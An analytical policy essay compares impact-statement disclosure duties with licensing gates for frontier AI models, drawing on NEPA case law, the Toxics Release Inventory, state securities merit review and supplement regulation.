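# Impact Statements Versus Licensing for Frontier AI

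## The two kinds of rule and how to compare them

Lawmakers who want to limit the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models can choose between two kinds of law. One requires a developer to study a model's likely effects and publish the results, then lets the developer proceed. The other forbids the developer to train or release the model until a regulator grants permission. US law already uses both in other fields. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to write an impact statement, which predicts the effects of a proposed action and compares the alternatives, before they go ahead. Drug law bars a company from selling a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it.

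As of December 2026, Congress has passed neither kind of rule for frontier AI. In September the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Members of both parties support bills that would make safety frameworks compulsory. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), divided government leaves the scope and timing of any such law uncertain.

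A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is the company that trains it. Because the label moves whenever a better model appears, legislators usually define it by a proxy, the amount of computation used to train the model. The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶ (Sexton 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*). By June 2025, at least 30 models had crossed the European threshold, but only a handful had crossed the American one. Sexton cites forecasts from the research group Epoch AI that 357 models will have crossed the European threshold and 239 the American one by 2030, so a rule that costs a fixed sum per model would cost far more in total by then.

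### Training, internal use and release

A rule can apply at three moments. The earliest is training, the months of computation that give a model its abilities. No finished model exists to test at that point, so the regulator must judge a plan. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a gradual path in which companies first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit a structured case that each run is acceptably safe, and may eventually need preapproval, as some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches already do. The main reason to start so early is theft. Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, point out that outsiders can steal a model, or insiders leak it, before its release.

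Next, the developer uses the model inside the company. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. Developers must still submit periodic private reports under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Some models may never go on sale, and a rule that applies only at release would miss them.

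Release is the stage most like the sale of a drug. The developer either offers the model to the public as a service or publishes its trained parameters as an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can run and alter. A regulator can then examine a finished product, but a mistake may be hard to reverse. Anderljung and colleagues recount that when Meta gave researchers access to the parameters of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week.

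### What happens if the regulator does nothing

The two kinds of law differ most clearly when the regulator does not respond. A disclosure-only duty is a legal duty to study, document or publish risks that gives no one the power to refuse permission, so the developer can file its documents and proceed. An agency may fine the developer for a missing or false report, but it cannot block the activity by withholding permission. An approval gate forbids an activity until a regulator grants permission, so a developer that gets no answer must keep waiting.

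Licensing is the usual form of the approval gate. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) defines a licence as authorisation to do something that the law otherwise prohibits. *Certified Safe* (2024) contains a full design for AI licensing, modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. The regulator would first authorise training. During monitored training, the regulator would list requirements and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The regulator would permit deployment, with conditions, only after the developer had run the experiments and the regulator had checked the results.

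Governments have not treated software this way. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) describes "technology first, then regulation" as the received wisdom of Western policy, with only exceptional fields such as nuclear technology and human cloning facing obligations in advance that can amount to a ban. Supporters of licensing want AI to join these exceptions, partly because it would give companies a stronger incentive to comply. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts drug companies, which have a strong motive to comply because they cannot otherwise enter the market, with technology firms, which often treat fines as a budgeted expense.

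The default also determines who has the burden of proof. In its case for the drug model, AI Now Institute says that review before sale makes the manufacturer show that a product is safe, instead of leaving the public or an enforcement agency to find the harm after it has happened. A disclosure-only duty requires the developer to produce evidence, but the developer can release the model even if the evidence is thin, and anyone who thinks the model is dangerous has to show why.

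Several rules fall between impact statements and licensing. Registration requires a developer to put itself or its model on an official list. In an audit, an independent evaluator tests the developer's models or examines its safety practices. A notice-and-wait rule requires the developer to notify the regulator and wait a fixed time. A stop order from an agency or court halts a model already in development or use.

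| Rule | Who must act | Who bears the burden of proof | What the regulator's silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure-only duty | The developer, by publishing | Anyone who objects | The developer proceeds |
| Registration | The developer, by filing | Anyone who objects | The developer proceeds once it has filed |
| Audit | The developer and the independent evaluator | The developer, before the evaluator | The developer proceeds, unless the law makes a pass compulsory |
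| Notice-and-wait rule | The developer first, then the regulator | The regulator, once the developer has filed | The developer waits out the period, then proceeds |
| Stop order | The agency or court | The agency | The model stays in development or use |
| Approval gate | The developer first, then the regulator | The developer | The developer keeps waiting |

A law's name is a poor guide to which row it belongs in. Guha and colleagues describe registration as closer to ticking a box than to a review, yet US pesticide "registration" involves an official evaluation of costs and benefits and works as a licence. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that registration of frontier models matters mainly as infrastructure that a government needs before it can make and apply other rules.

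The same caution applies to the bills now before Congress. The American AI Security Act would require developers to submit models to the National Security Agency for a 30-day review, which the government could extend by another 30 days, and developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer could deploy if the government missed its deadline, so the bill combines a gate with the default of a notice-and-wait rule. A draft bill from Anthropic relies on a stop order, which the Commerce Department would have to seek from a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would make independent audits a national standard, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan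 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

### Effectiveness, capture and new entrants

Any of these rules can fail by leaving developers' conduct unchanged, by coming under the control of the firms it regulates, or by shutting out newcomers. We can compare the rules by how well they avoid each of these failures.

A rule is effective if it changes what developers do, for example by leading them to run a test they would have skipped, add a safeguard, or delay or cancel a release. The volume of documents it produces does not measure this. A rule can also be effective without giving the regulator a veto. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after registration became compulsory, and they think AI developers might likewise build better internal controls. A licensing rule can fail if developers evade it. *Certified Safe* lists developers using a model without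 authorisation, for example inside the company, among the main difficulties for its own scheme.

Capture is a regulator's drift toward serving the firms it regulates instead of the public, and it often starts with a gap in knowledge. Anderljung and colleagues warn that an agency without enough expertise will know less than the companies it oversees, which invites capture. They suggest cooling-off periods before officials can join the industry, rotation of staff and reliance on independent experts. Disclosure offers some protection, since journalists and academics can read the published reports too. Licensing gives companies more to gain from a friendly official, because that official can grant or refuse permission instead of only collecting documents.

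Fixed costs hurt new entrants most. Hiring a safety team and lawyers may be a minor expense for a large developer but a prohibitive one for a company of thirty people. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that licensing could consolidate the market among a few well-resourced companies, and adds that many such concerns also apply to registration, disclosure and auditing. Subsidies and exemptions for small firms can help, but exemptions can make a rule less effective. Guha and colleagues note that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a licence that applied only to companies with many users would not have covered that release.

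### The two errors

A regulator that can refuse approval can make two mistakes. It can approve a dangerous model, and people then suffer the harm that licensing was meant to prevent. It can also hold back a safe model, and people lose the benefits it would have brought in the meantime. This second loss is easy to overlook because its victims can't be identified. Holding back safe models may even reduce safety. Anderljung and colleagues worry that regulation could burden research on making AI reliable, and they expect that safe frontier models could help society defend itself against harmful ones.

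The burden of proof determines which mistakes a rule produces in doubtful cases. Testers may find no severe risk in a model but remain unsure, perhaps because users might later combine it with tools the testers lacked. Under licensing, the regulator holds back all such models, including the safe ones, because their developers have not proved their case, whereas a disclosure-only rule lets developers release them all, including the dangerous ones. A mistaken approval may also do more damage than a release without review, because approval makes people less cautious. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which favours transparency about pre-deployment tests, cautions that readers may take such tests as assurances of safety.

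### When a gate is worth its cost

Disclosure stops some dangerous models by itself. A developer may discover a problem while writing the report, or customers may refuse the product after reading it. The case for a gate therefore rests on the additional models that it stops. A gate beats disclosure when

p × (G − D) × H > C

where p is the probability that a given frontier model is dangerous, G is the share of dangerous models that the gate stops, D is the share that disclosure stops, H is the average harm from a dangerous model that nobody stops, and C is the gate's extra cost per model. That cost includes the regulator's staff, the developer's additional testing and the value that people lose while safe models wait.

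The figures in this example are invented for illustration. Let p be 5%, G 60%, D 20% and H $20 billion. With no rule, the expected harm from each new model is 5% of $20 billion, or $1 billion. Disclosure cuts that to $800 million and the gate cuts it to $400 million. The gate is therefore worth up to $400 million more per model than disclosure, and it is justified if its extra cost per model is lower than that.

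Each ten-point drop in the gate's detection rate, G, lowers its value by $100 million. A gate that stops 40% of dangerous models is worth $200 million, and one that stops 30% is worth $100 million. At 20%, it does no better than disclosure, and any extra cost is wasted. The detection rate can also fall because the gate applies at the wrong moment. If a quarter of the harm comes from theft or internal use before release, a gate at release alone stops 45% of the total instead of 60%. Its value then drops to $250 million, assuming the disclosure duty covers the earlier stages and still stops 20%.

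Delay adds to the other side of the inequality. If each month of waiting costs $100 million for a safe model, and 19 models in 20 are safe, then each month of review adds about $95 million to the average cost. A review of a little over four months uses up the $400 million, even before counting the agency's own spending. A faster review costs less but may also detect less.

Much of the political disagreement concerns p and H. If the harm is $1 billion, the damage threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, the same gate is worth only $20 million per model. If the harm is $2 trillion, the gate is worth $400 million per model even if just one model in 2,000 is dangerous. People who fear a rare catastrophe and people who expect frequent, moderate harm can therefore put the same value on a gate.

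Nobody can yet measure p. Baker Botts observed in November 2026 that none of the incidents disclosed by leading laboratories had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, so there is no record of disasters from which to compute a rate. The lack of disasters so far is also weak evidence about models more capable than today's. H is a guess for the same reason. Expert opinion is a poor substitute. AP reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI's future going very badly at 1 in 4, but that is a judgement about a whole technology and cannot be converted into a figure per model.

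The detection rates are no better known. To measure G, someone would need a set of models already known to be dangerous and would have to count how many the regulator's tests caught. Anderljung and colleagues judged in 2023 that the tests were at an early stage and that the field still had to make them standardised, objective and strongly indicative of dangerous abilities. Government testers have gained experience since then, but the models have also changed. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. Guha and colleagues also argue that testing is difficult in principle, because a general-purpose model has no typical use for a test to imitate in the way a crash test imitates a typical crash.

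Experience with a working gate would only partly fill these gaps. A regulator that approves a dangerous model learns of its error from the harm that follows, but one that holds back a safe model gets no such evidence because the public never uses that model. None of the four unknowns on the left of the inequality has a measured value today. Part of the cost on the right is easier to measure, because an agency can count its staff and the days it takes to decide.

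## The US environmental impact statement: a duty to study without a veto

The National Environmental Policy Act, or NEPA, has imposed a disclosure-only duty on federal agencies since President Nixon signed it on 1 January 1970. It affects a company only when a project needs federal money, land or a permit. Agencies, courts and researchers have since built up a large record of what a duty to study can do.

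### From proposal to lawsuit

Section 102(2)(C) of the Act requires an agency to include a detailed statement with every proposal for a major federal action that would significantly affect the human environment. The original text, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), lists five subjects for the statement: the action's effects, its unavoidable harms, the alternatives to it, the relationship between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of resources.

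An agency usually does not write a full statement. If the action belongs to a type that normally has no significant effect, such as routine maintenance, the agency applies a "categorical exclusion" and writes little or nothing. If the agency is unsure whether the effects will be significant, it writes a short environmental assessment. It then either issues a finding of no significant impact, which closes the review, or writes the full statement.

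To begin a full statement, the agency publishes a notice of intent and asks the public which effects and alternatives it should study. Under the government-wide rules that applied until 2025, it then published a draft, gave the public 45 days to comment, and answered serious objections in the final version. It had to wait at least 30 days after that before issuing a record of decision, which states what it chose and why.

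Opponents can then sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies, because NEPA itself gives them no right to sue. If the agency skipped a step or ignored an important effect, a judge can cancel the approval until the agency fixes its work, but a judge cannot reject a project under NEPA for being harmful.

### What the courts made of the duty

An early case about a nuclear power plant in Maryland, *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), gave NEPA its force. The Commission attached an environmental report to each licence application but told its hearing boards to disregard environmental questions that nobody had raised. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that agencies must weigh environmental costs at every important stage of a decision, and that judges can enforce this. After that ruling, a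 citizens' group could halt a project by showing that its environmental review was defective.

In *Robertson*, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that NEPA requires an agency to discuss ways to reduce environmental harm in reasonable detail but does not oblige it to adopt any of them. The Forest Service had compared five levels of development and approved a company's ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Service estimated that the valley's mule deer herd could shrink by 15 percent, while the state's game department warned that it could shrink by more than half. An appeals court ruled that the Service needed a complete plan to reduce the harm before approving the resort, and the Supreme Court reversed. The Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected the whole herd to disappear, because NEPA forbids "uninformed" rather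 than "unwise" action. The Court also held that an agency with incomplete information need not analyse the worst case.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to interfere less. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, had written more than 3,600 pages about an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of Utah. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. cancelled the approval because the Board had not studied closely enough the drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, 8 to 0. Justice Kavanaugh called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review*, 2025) and required courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on what to study and in how much depth. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells,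 a court that finds a statement deficient should now let the approval stand unless it has reason to think the agency could not fix the problem.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes it as an end to lower courts using procedure to kill projects, and notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled for a NEPA challenger. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) reads it more narrowly. The Board had no legal power to refuse a railway because of what the railway's customers shipped, so a study of oil drilling could not have affected its decision. An agency with that power, such as one that leases public land for drilling, may still have to study the later effects.

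### Page limits, deadlines and the end of the common rules

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 amended NEPA to limit the length and duration of reviews. A full statement can be up to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, not counting appendices, and the agency has two years to finish it. An assessment can be up to 75 pages and take up to one year. Agencies can extend the deadlines, and a project's sponsor can go to court if an agency misses one. Under a 2025 law, a sponsor can pay 125 percent of the expected cost of the review, and the agency must then complete a full statement within a year.

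Page limits alone had already failed under the older rules, which advised the same 150 and 300 pages. Wedeking (2025) cites a government survey of 656 statements from 2013 to 2018, which found that they averaged 661 pages and that 7 percent kept to 150. He argues that agencies wrote longer documents to protect themselves because courts often agreed with opponents that an agency could have studied some point further.

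Each agency now follows its own NEPA procedures, which the law firm Pillsbury calls a decentralised system. Common rules had applied since 1978, when the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that NEPA created, issued binding regulations under an order from President Carter. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The office concluded in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) that it had no authority to bind other agencies without the order, and it made the removal of its regulations final on 8 January 2026. The statute still requires agencies to invite comments when they announce a full statement, but the 45 days for comment on a draft came from the regulations, so the public's role now depends more on the agency.

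### How many statements, how long they take, and what they change

Agencies write few full statements. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) counts 1,903 final statements over fifteen years, or about 127 a year, and estimates that about 99 percent of reviews end with an exclusion or an assessment. The National Association of Environmental Professionals' *2024 Annual NEPA Report* (2025), which counts both draft and final statements, finds that the total fell from 381 in 2015 to 221 in 2024.

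Full statements that agencies finished in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years from the notice of intent, down from 3.6 years in 2019, and 41 percent took two years or less. The National Association of Environmental Professionals gives a median of 2.8 years and a mean of 4.4 for 2024. Its sample includes supplements to earlier statements, which the White House data exclude, and this may explain part of the gap. A few very slow reviews raise the mean, including fifteen statements in the White House data that took between 13 and 14 years. These figures also include delays when an applicant loses its funding or Congress steps in, so they don't show how much work a review took. Nobody has established how long the same projects would have taken without a review.

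Few reviews lead to lawsuits. Columbia Law School cites a study by John Ruple and Kayla Race of 1,499 federal cases, which found that opponents litigated only one in 450 NEPA decisions between 2001 and 2013. Because those decisions include many routine reviews, the risk for a large, disputed project is probably much higher. Agencies also usually win. They won 19 of the 26 substantive NEPA rulings that federal appeals courts issued in 2024. Neither figure reflects what agencies do to avoid being sued. The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank, reports that agencies with short review times, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to face a lawsuit. It warns that shorter reviews may backfire, though the Forest Service also makes unusually contentious decisions about logging.

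Evidence on whether statements change projects is much thinner. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the procedures are "almost certain to affect" what agencies decide, but it offered no data. Researchers cannot observe the same project with and without a review, so they rely mainly on case files and interviews. Even in a well-documented case, the effect of the review is hard to isolate. The Forest Service considered a resort for 10,500 skiers at Sandy Butte but approved one for 8,200, and it ordered officials to work on protecting deer and air quality. The resort's opponents lost in court, but it was never built. The review, the years of delay and the developer's finances may each have contributed.

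Agencies also change projects to avoid writing a full statement. An agency that moves a road away from a wetland, for example, may then be able to find that the remaining effects are not significant, which lawyers call a mitigated finding of no significant impact. *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (Karkkainen, 2002) argues that these changes may be among the Act's most important benefits, because a full statement is expensive enough that agencies will improve a project to avoid writing one. The effect is hard to measure because no central record shows what the agency first intended, and agencies often don't check whether the promised measures were carried out. An agency can also abuse this option by understating the harm. *Using AI in NEPA Review* (Saren, 2025) reports that more than half of NEPA suits against the Forest Service alleged that it had wrongly omitted a statement or an assessment.

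### State laws that require agencies to reduce harm

Some states require agencies to reduce environmental harm as well as study it. Under the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, a state or local agency may not approve a project with significant effects if a feasible alternative or safeguard would substantially lessen them. If serious harm remains, the agency can still approve the project, but it must explain in writing why the benefits outweigh the harm. New York's State Environmental Quality Review Act of 1975 requires an agency to find, before approving a project, that the project avoids or minimises harm as far as practicable, given social and economic considerations. Either law would have required the agency in the Sandy Butte case to adopt feasible protections for the deer.

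A duty to mitigate can shape a project even if no regulator wants to stop it. It also gives opponents more to sue over, because they can dispute whether a safeguard was feasible as well as whether the agency studied it. In 2025, California's legislature exempted most urban infill housing from the state's environmental review law after years of complaints that neighbours used it to block homes. A mitigation duty for AI would require developers to adopt the workable safeguards identified in their own studies. A regulator or court with technical skill would have to judge which safeguards are workable, though it would not necessarily need a veto.

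### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress created a disclosure duty for private firms in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Larger factories must report every year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant as the Toxics Release Inventory. The law sets no limit on releases, but reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and the end of the 1990s.

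Investors seem to have supplied some of the pressure. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that the reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in 1989 when the EPA first published the data. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their emissions more than other firms in their industries.

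The decline may overstate the real improvement. Congress tightened air pollution law in the same period, and the EPA ran a voluntary programme to cut some of the same chemicals. Companies may also estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new estimation method can lower the reported figure without reducing pollution. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared company reports with readings from EPA air monitors in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006). They found that the monitors did not always show drops as large as the companies reported, and they found signs of inaccurate reporting for lead and nitric acid.

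The inventory is in one respect a closer model for AI than NEPA, because it binds private firms and does not depend on any government decision. Its figures are also easy to compare, since a pound of lead from one factory can be compared with a pound from another. AI developers choose many of their own tests and have no common unit of danger. A legislature could require the same tests and incident counts from every frontier developer, which would let investors and customers rank the developers. The figures would still come from the companies, so independent evaluators would have to repeat some of the tests, much as the air monitors checked the factories' figures.

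### A private release has no public decision to inform

NEPA works by improving a decision that a public agency has to make anyway. The decision to release an AI model belongs to the company, and ordinarily no agency has a permit to grant or withhold. Officials who read a statement modelled on NEPA would therefore have no decision to make.

Federal involvement elsewhere in the industry does not fill the gap. For example, an agency might have to review a data centre on federal land, including its demand for water and electricity. But if the agency has no power over the models trained there, the reasoning in *Seven County* suggests that it need not study what those models could do. NEPA also concerns the environment, so most of the harms people fear from AI would probably fall outside it.

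Congress could attach AI statements to choices that the government already makes, such as which models to buy. Officials would then read the statements, but a company that did not sell to the government would not be covered. Congress could instead require government approval for each release, with the statement as part of the application. The remaining option is to require developers to prepare the statements, and to require their directors to consider them and publish their reasons before each release.

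Directors have a commercial interest in going ahead, which makes them less neutral than NEPA's ideal official. The contrast is smaller in practice, since federal agencies often favour the projects they review. Eight years before the company applied, the Forest Service had identified Sandy Butte as the best site in the state for a large ski resort. The larger difference is that the Administrative Procedure Act applies to agencies, so nobody could use it to challenge a private developer's statement. Congress would have to decide who may sue and whether a judge could halt a release.

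### What a frontier developer's statement would contain

The five subjects in section 102(2)(C) translate readily to a model release.

| Subject in NEPA | What a frontier developer would write |
|---|---|
| Effects of the action | Results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and likely effects on users |
| Harms it cannot avoid | Risks that remain after the developer adds safeguards, including how often testers got around them |
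| Alternatives | Delay, release to selected customers, a less capable model or no release |
| Short-term use and long-term productivity | Gains from an early release, compared with lasting effects such as dependence on the model |
| Irreversible commitments | Publication of the model's parameters, which the developer cannot recall |

The discussion of alternatives would probably add most to current practice, because developers' existing reports mainly describe the release the company has chosen. Timing would be harder to settle, because the Supreme Court wanted agencies to discover harms before they commit resources, and a developer commits most of its money at training, when it knows least about the model. The Forest Service handled a similar problem in stages, with a general study before the permit and further analysis before construction. A developer could likewise write a short statement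 before training and add to it before internal use and again before release.

A legislature that copied NEPA closely would copy the rule that agencies need not analyse the worst case. The White House office dropped its requirement for such an analysis in 1986, partly because critics thought it gave too much weight to highly speculative harms. Unlikely disasters are a main reason for regulating frontier AI, so an AI law would need to require that analysis in its own text.

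The readers would include security agencies, academics, journalists, customers and investors, some of whom could act even if the developer went ahead. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that the Sandy Butte statement warned the county and state, which controlled wood stoves and building near the deer's winter range, in time to respond. A warning that a model can find flaws in common software would similarly let software companies fix them before attackers use them. Yet a detailed account of those abilities could help attackers, so a developer would have to give some results to the government in confidence. The public would then see less of the evidence than readers of NEPA statements usually do.

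### Paperwork, delay and the reply

Critics expect such a law to produce long documents and slow releases. Dobkin (2025) describes how lawsuits widened NEPA reviews and made them slower and more expensive, until people asked whether a disclosure law had become a tool for blocking projects. The Board approved the Utah railway in December 2021, for example, but construction had still not begun when the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025. A similar delay would outlast the commercial life of most frontier models. The earlier example used an invented cost of about $95 million a month for an average model. At that rate, a median NEPA review of 26 months would cost nearly $2.5 billion, about six times what the gate in that example was worth.

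Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI* makes a different objection, that nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. An impact assessment may suit a bank that builds a system to score loan applications, but a dentist trying out a chatbot cannot say how she will use it until she has used it. The argument targets state anti-discrimination laws that would require assessments from thousands of ordinary businesses. A law for frontier developers would cover far fewer companies, with staff who already test their models. These companies could not foresee every use either, but they could report which dangerous tasks their models can perform.

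NEPA's defenders reply that delay is less common than its critics suggest. Columbia Law School cites research by David Adelman, who found that most federal energy projects go through streamlined reviews or avoid federal regulation altogether. An AI statute could prevent much of the delay by setting a short deadline, limiting the statement's length and allowing courts to order a better one without stopping the model's release.

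But the burden also gives NEPA some of its power. Agencies redesign projects partly to avoid a long statement and a lawsuit that could stop work. Without either threat, a developer can publish a thin statement on time and release the model it had planned. A law could keep some of the incentive by requiring only a much shorter statement from developers that commit to specific safeguards, such as keeping the model's parameters private. An agency would need the power to check the safeguards and penalise developers that dropped them.

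## Disclosure and approval side by side: securities and dietary supplements

No agency ran an approval process alongside NEPA for the same projects, so NEPA's record cannot show what requiring approval would have added. Securities and dietary supplements allow a closer comparison. For much of the twentieth century, a company selling shares to the American public had to disclose its finances to a federal agency and, in many states, also convince an official that the offer was fair. Today, a company selling a new pill in the United States needs FDA approval if the pill is legally a drug, but usually not if it is legally a dietary supplement.

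### Two rules for selling shares

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company must file a registration statement before it sells shares to the public. The statement describes the company and the terms of the offer and includes independently audited accounts. Staff at the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) choose which statements to review and generally send comments within 30 days (SEC 1997). The company amends the statement until the staff have no more comments. The SEC then declares it "effective", and sales can begin.

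Under the federal rule, the SEC can hold up a sale if the documents leave out something important, but it cannot refuse a company because it thinks the shares are a bad investment. Buyers can also sue if the registration statement turns out to be false.

The states had started earlier and gone further. Kansas passed the first "blue sky law" in 1911, named for promoters who reportedly had nothing but the blue skies of Kansas behind their shares. According to the Wisconsin Department of Financial Institutions' *A Brief History of Securities Regulation*, the law barred offerings that were "unfair, unjust, inequitable or oppressive" or did not promise a fair return. Lawyers call this kind of judgement merit review, and about 40 states still practised it in 1997. Many of them limited the shares that insiders could buy cheaply just before an offering, or capped the offering price at a multiple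 of the company's earnings. If a company would not change its terms, the state could refuse registration, which barred the company from selling the shares there.

Congress considered the state model in 1933 and rejected it. Braisted explains in *State Registration of Securities* (2000) that legislators thought federal merit review unworkable and feared that investors would read approval as a government endorsement of shares that always carry some risk. In 1996 Congress went further and barred the states from reviewing mutual funds, some private offerings and shares listed on the main national exchanges. The states kept their power to prosecute fraud.

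Merit review survived mostly for small companies. One law firm told the SEC about an offering in 15 states, three of which objected to its terms. The company could not satisfy two of them and withdrew the offering in those states. California still reviewed the merits of some offerings when Brockmeyer (2021) called for a change in the state's system.

### Massachusetts and Apple

Apple Computer first sold shares to the public on 12 December 1980. *An 'Orderly' Debut For Apple* (Cole, 1980) reported that the underwriters sold five million shares at $22 each and that the price closed at $28.75. Massachusetts officials had barred the sale there as "too risky". Their rules capped the price of a new share at 20 times earnings, according to Fast Company Middle East, and Apple's price was about 90 times.

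Apple did not offer the shares in 20 states, either because it expected few sales or because it expected trouble with regulators. It did not try to sell them in Illinois, where many people wanted to buy. Texas approved the offering after a long review, and the official in charge told Cole that it was "a close call". R Street's *If we had it to do over again, we would have barred* takes its title from an unnamed Massachusetts official's regret about the biotechnology company Genentech. Genentech had sold its shares at $35 two months earlier. They closed their first day at $71.25 and then fell to $39.

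The case is famous because Apple became one of the most valuable companies in the world, but the refusal was less clearly a mistake at the time than it looks now. By the summer of 1982, Apple's shares traded at about half the offering price, so an investor who had waited would have paid less. Critics also picked this case knowing how it turned out, and few people remember the expensive new companies that Massachusetts turned away and that later failed.

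Massachusetts could see how the Apple shares it had refused performed, because other states allowed the sale. The refusal also did little harm to Apple, which raised its money in those states. A refusal by a national regulator would have harmed the company far more and left no investors who had bought the shares to compare with those who could not.

### Did merit review protect investors?

Researchers have compared approved offerings with refused ones, and strict states with lenient ones. Both comparisons have selection problems. A refused company may fail because the refusal left it short of money. Risky companies may avoid strict states, so the review appears to exclude companies that no official judged. Fraudsters may also stay away, a benefit that doesn't show up in application records.

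Early studies in Wisconsin and Texas compared companies the state had approved with those it had refused. In both, the refused companies' shares did better in the first year but had fallen behind by the third. The Texas researchers thought their data supported the state's standards. Braisted, who wants to end state registration, replies that the refused companies' lack of capital may have caused their later decline.

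Hilke (1987), in *Minimum Quality Versus Disclosure Regulations*, avoided some of these problems. Hilke, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took more than 300 share offerings from each of 1973, 1976 and 1979 that had passed the SEC's disclosure review, and compared the whole group with those that qualified for sale in states with strict merit review. Returns on the qualified shares varied about 11 percent less over time. They were also about 4 percent lower on average, but that difference was not statistically significant. A cautious investor who held only one or two of the offerings might have gained from merit review.

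State officials had little success telling good offerings from bad. Strict states excluded high-return shares nearly as often as low-return ones and seldom all agreed about the same company. Hilke concluded that the pattern looked close to random. Exclusions like these prevent some losses, but only by reducing the number of sales.

Hilke counted a company that never applied in a state as one that failed its standard, which may make merit review look stricter than it was. His comparison between states would also miss the benefit when a strict state persuaded a company to improve its terms, because investors in every state received the better terms. Roy Mouer, a former Texas securities commissioner, told Whitaker (1983) that ending merit review would invite low-quality dealers into the state and increase fraud, a claim Hilke's figures do not settle.

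Merit review may have done the most harm to companies that never reached the stock market. Between March 1911 and April 1913, Kansas approved only 49 of the 111 companies that applied. Mahoney and Mei (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Blue Sky Laws on Capital Formation*, estimate that by 1914 Kansas had 16 percent less manufacturing capital per person than it would have had without its blue sky law. They compared Kansas with a weighted average of states that closely matched it before 1911. Nationally, they found about 2.6 extra business failures a year after a state adopted such a law, compared with an average of 9 per 1,000 businesses in 1909.

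But the states that adopted these laws early were poorer, and their manufacturing capital was already growing more slowly before 1911. Mahoney and Mei adjusted for railways, school spending and coal, but other differences may remain. They also cite Agrawal (2013), who found that companies already on the stock market grew more and paid higher dividends under the same laws. Both results could be right, since an official takes the blame when investors lose money but not when the economy grows slowly, and can turn away an unknown company more easily than a large one.

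The history also raises the possibility of regulatory capture. J.N. Dolley, the Kansas bank commissioner who promoted the law and then enforced it, had complained that people were withdrawing bank deposits to buy securities. Mahoney and Mei cite earlier work that found that lobbying by small banks contributed substantially to the spread of these laws. Dolley may have wanted to stop fraud, but each refusal also protected the banks he supervised from a competitor.

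Together, these studies support the view that merit review added little to federal disclosure and made it harder for new companies to raise money. They are weaker evidence against approval requirements in general, because merit review officials were trying to predict a company's future returns, which professional investors also do badly. An AI regulator that checks whether a model will give working instructions for a weapon is measuring something the model can already do, though the harm that follows still depends on how people use the model.

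### Supplements after 1994

Supplements are regulated under the opposite arrangement, in which a company can sell first and the regulator must find the harm. Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, companies can sell vitamins, herbs and similar products without showing the FDA that they are safe or effective. To remove a product, the FDA generally has to show that it presents a "significant or unreasonable risk" when people use it as the label suggests. In court, the government has the burden of proof.

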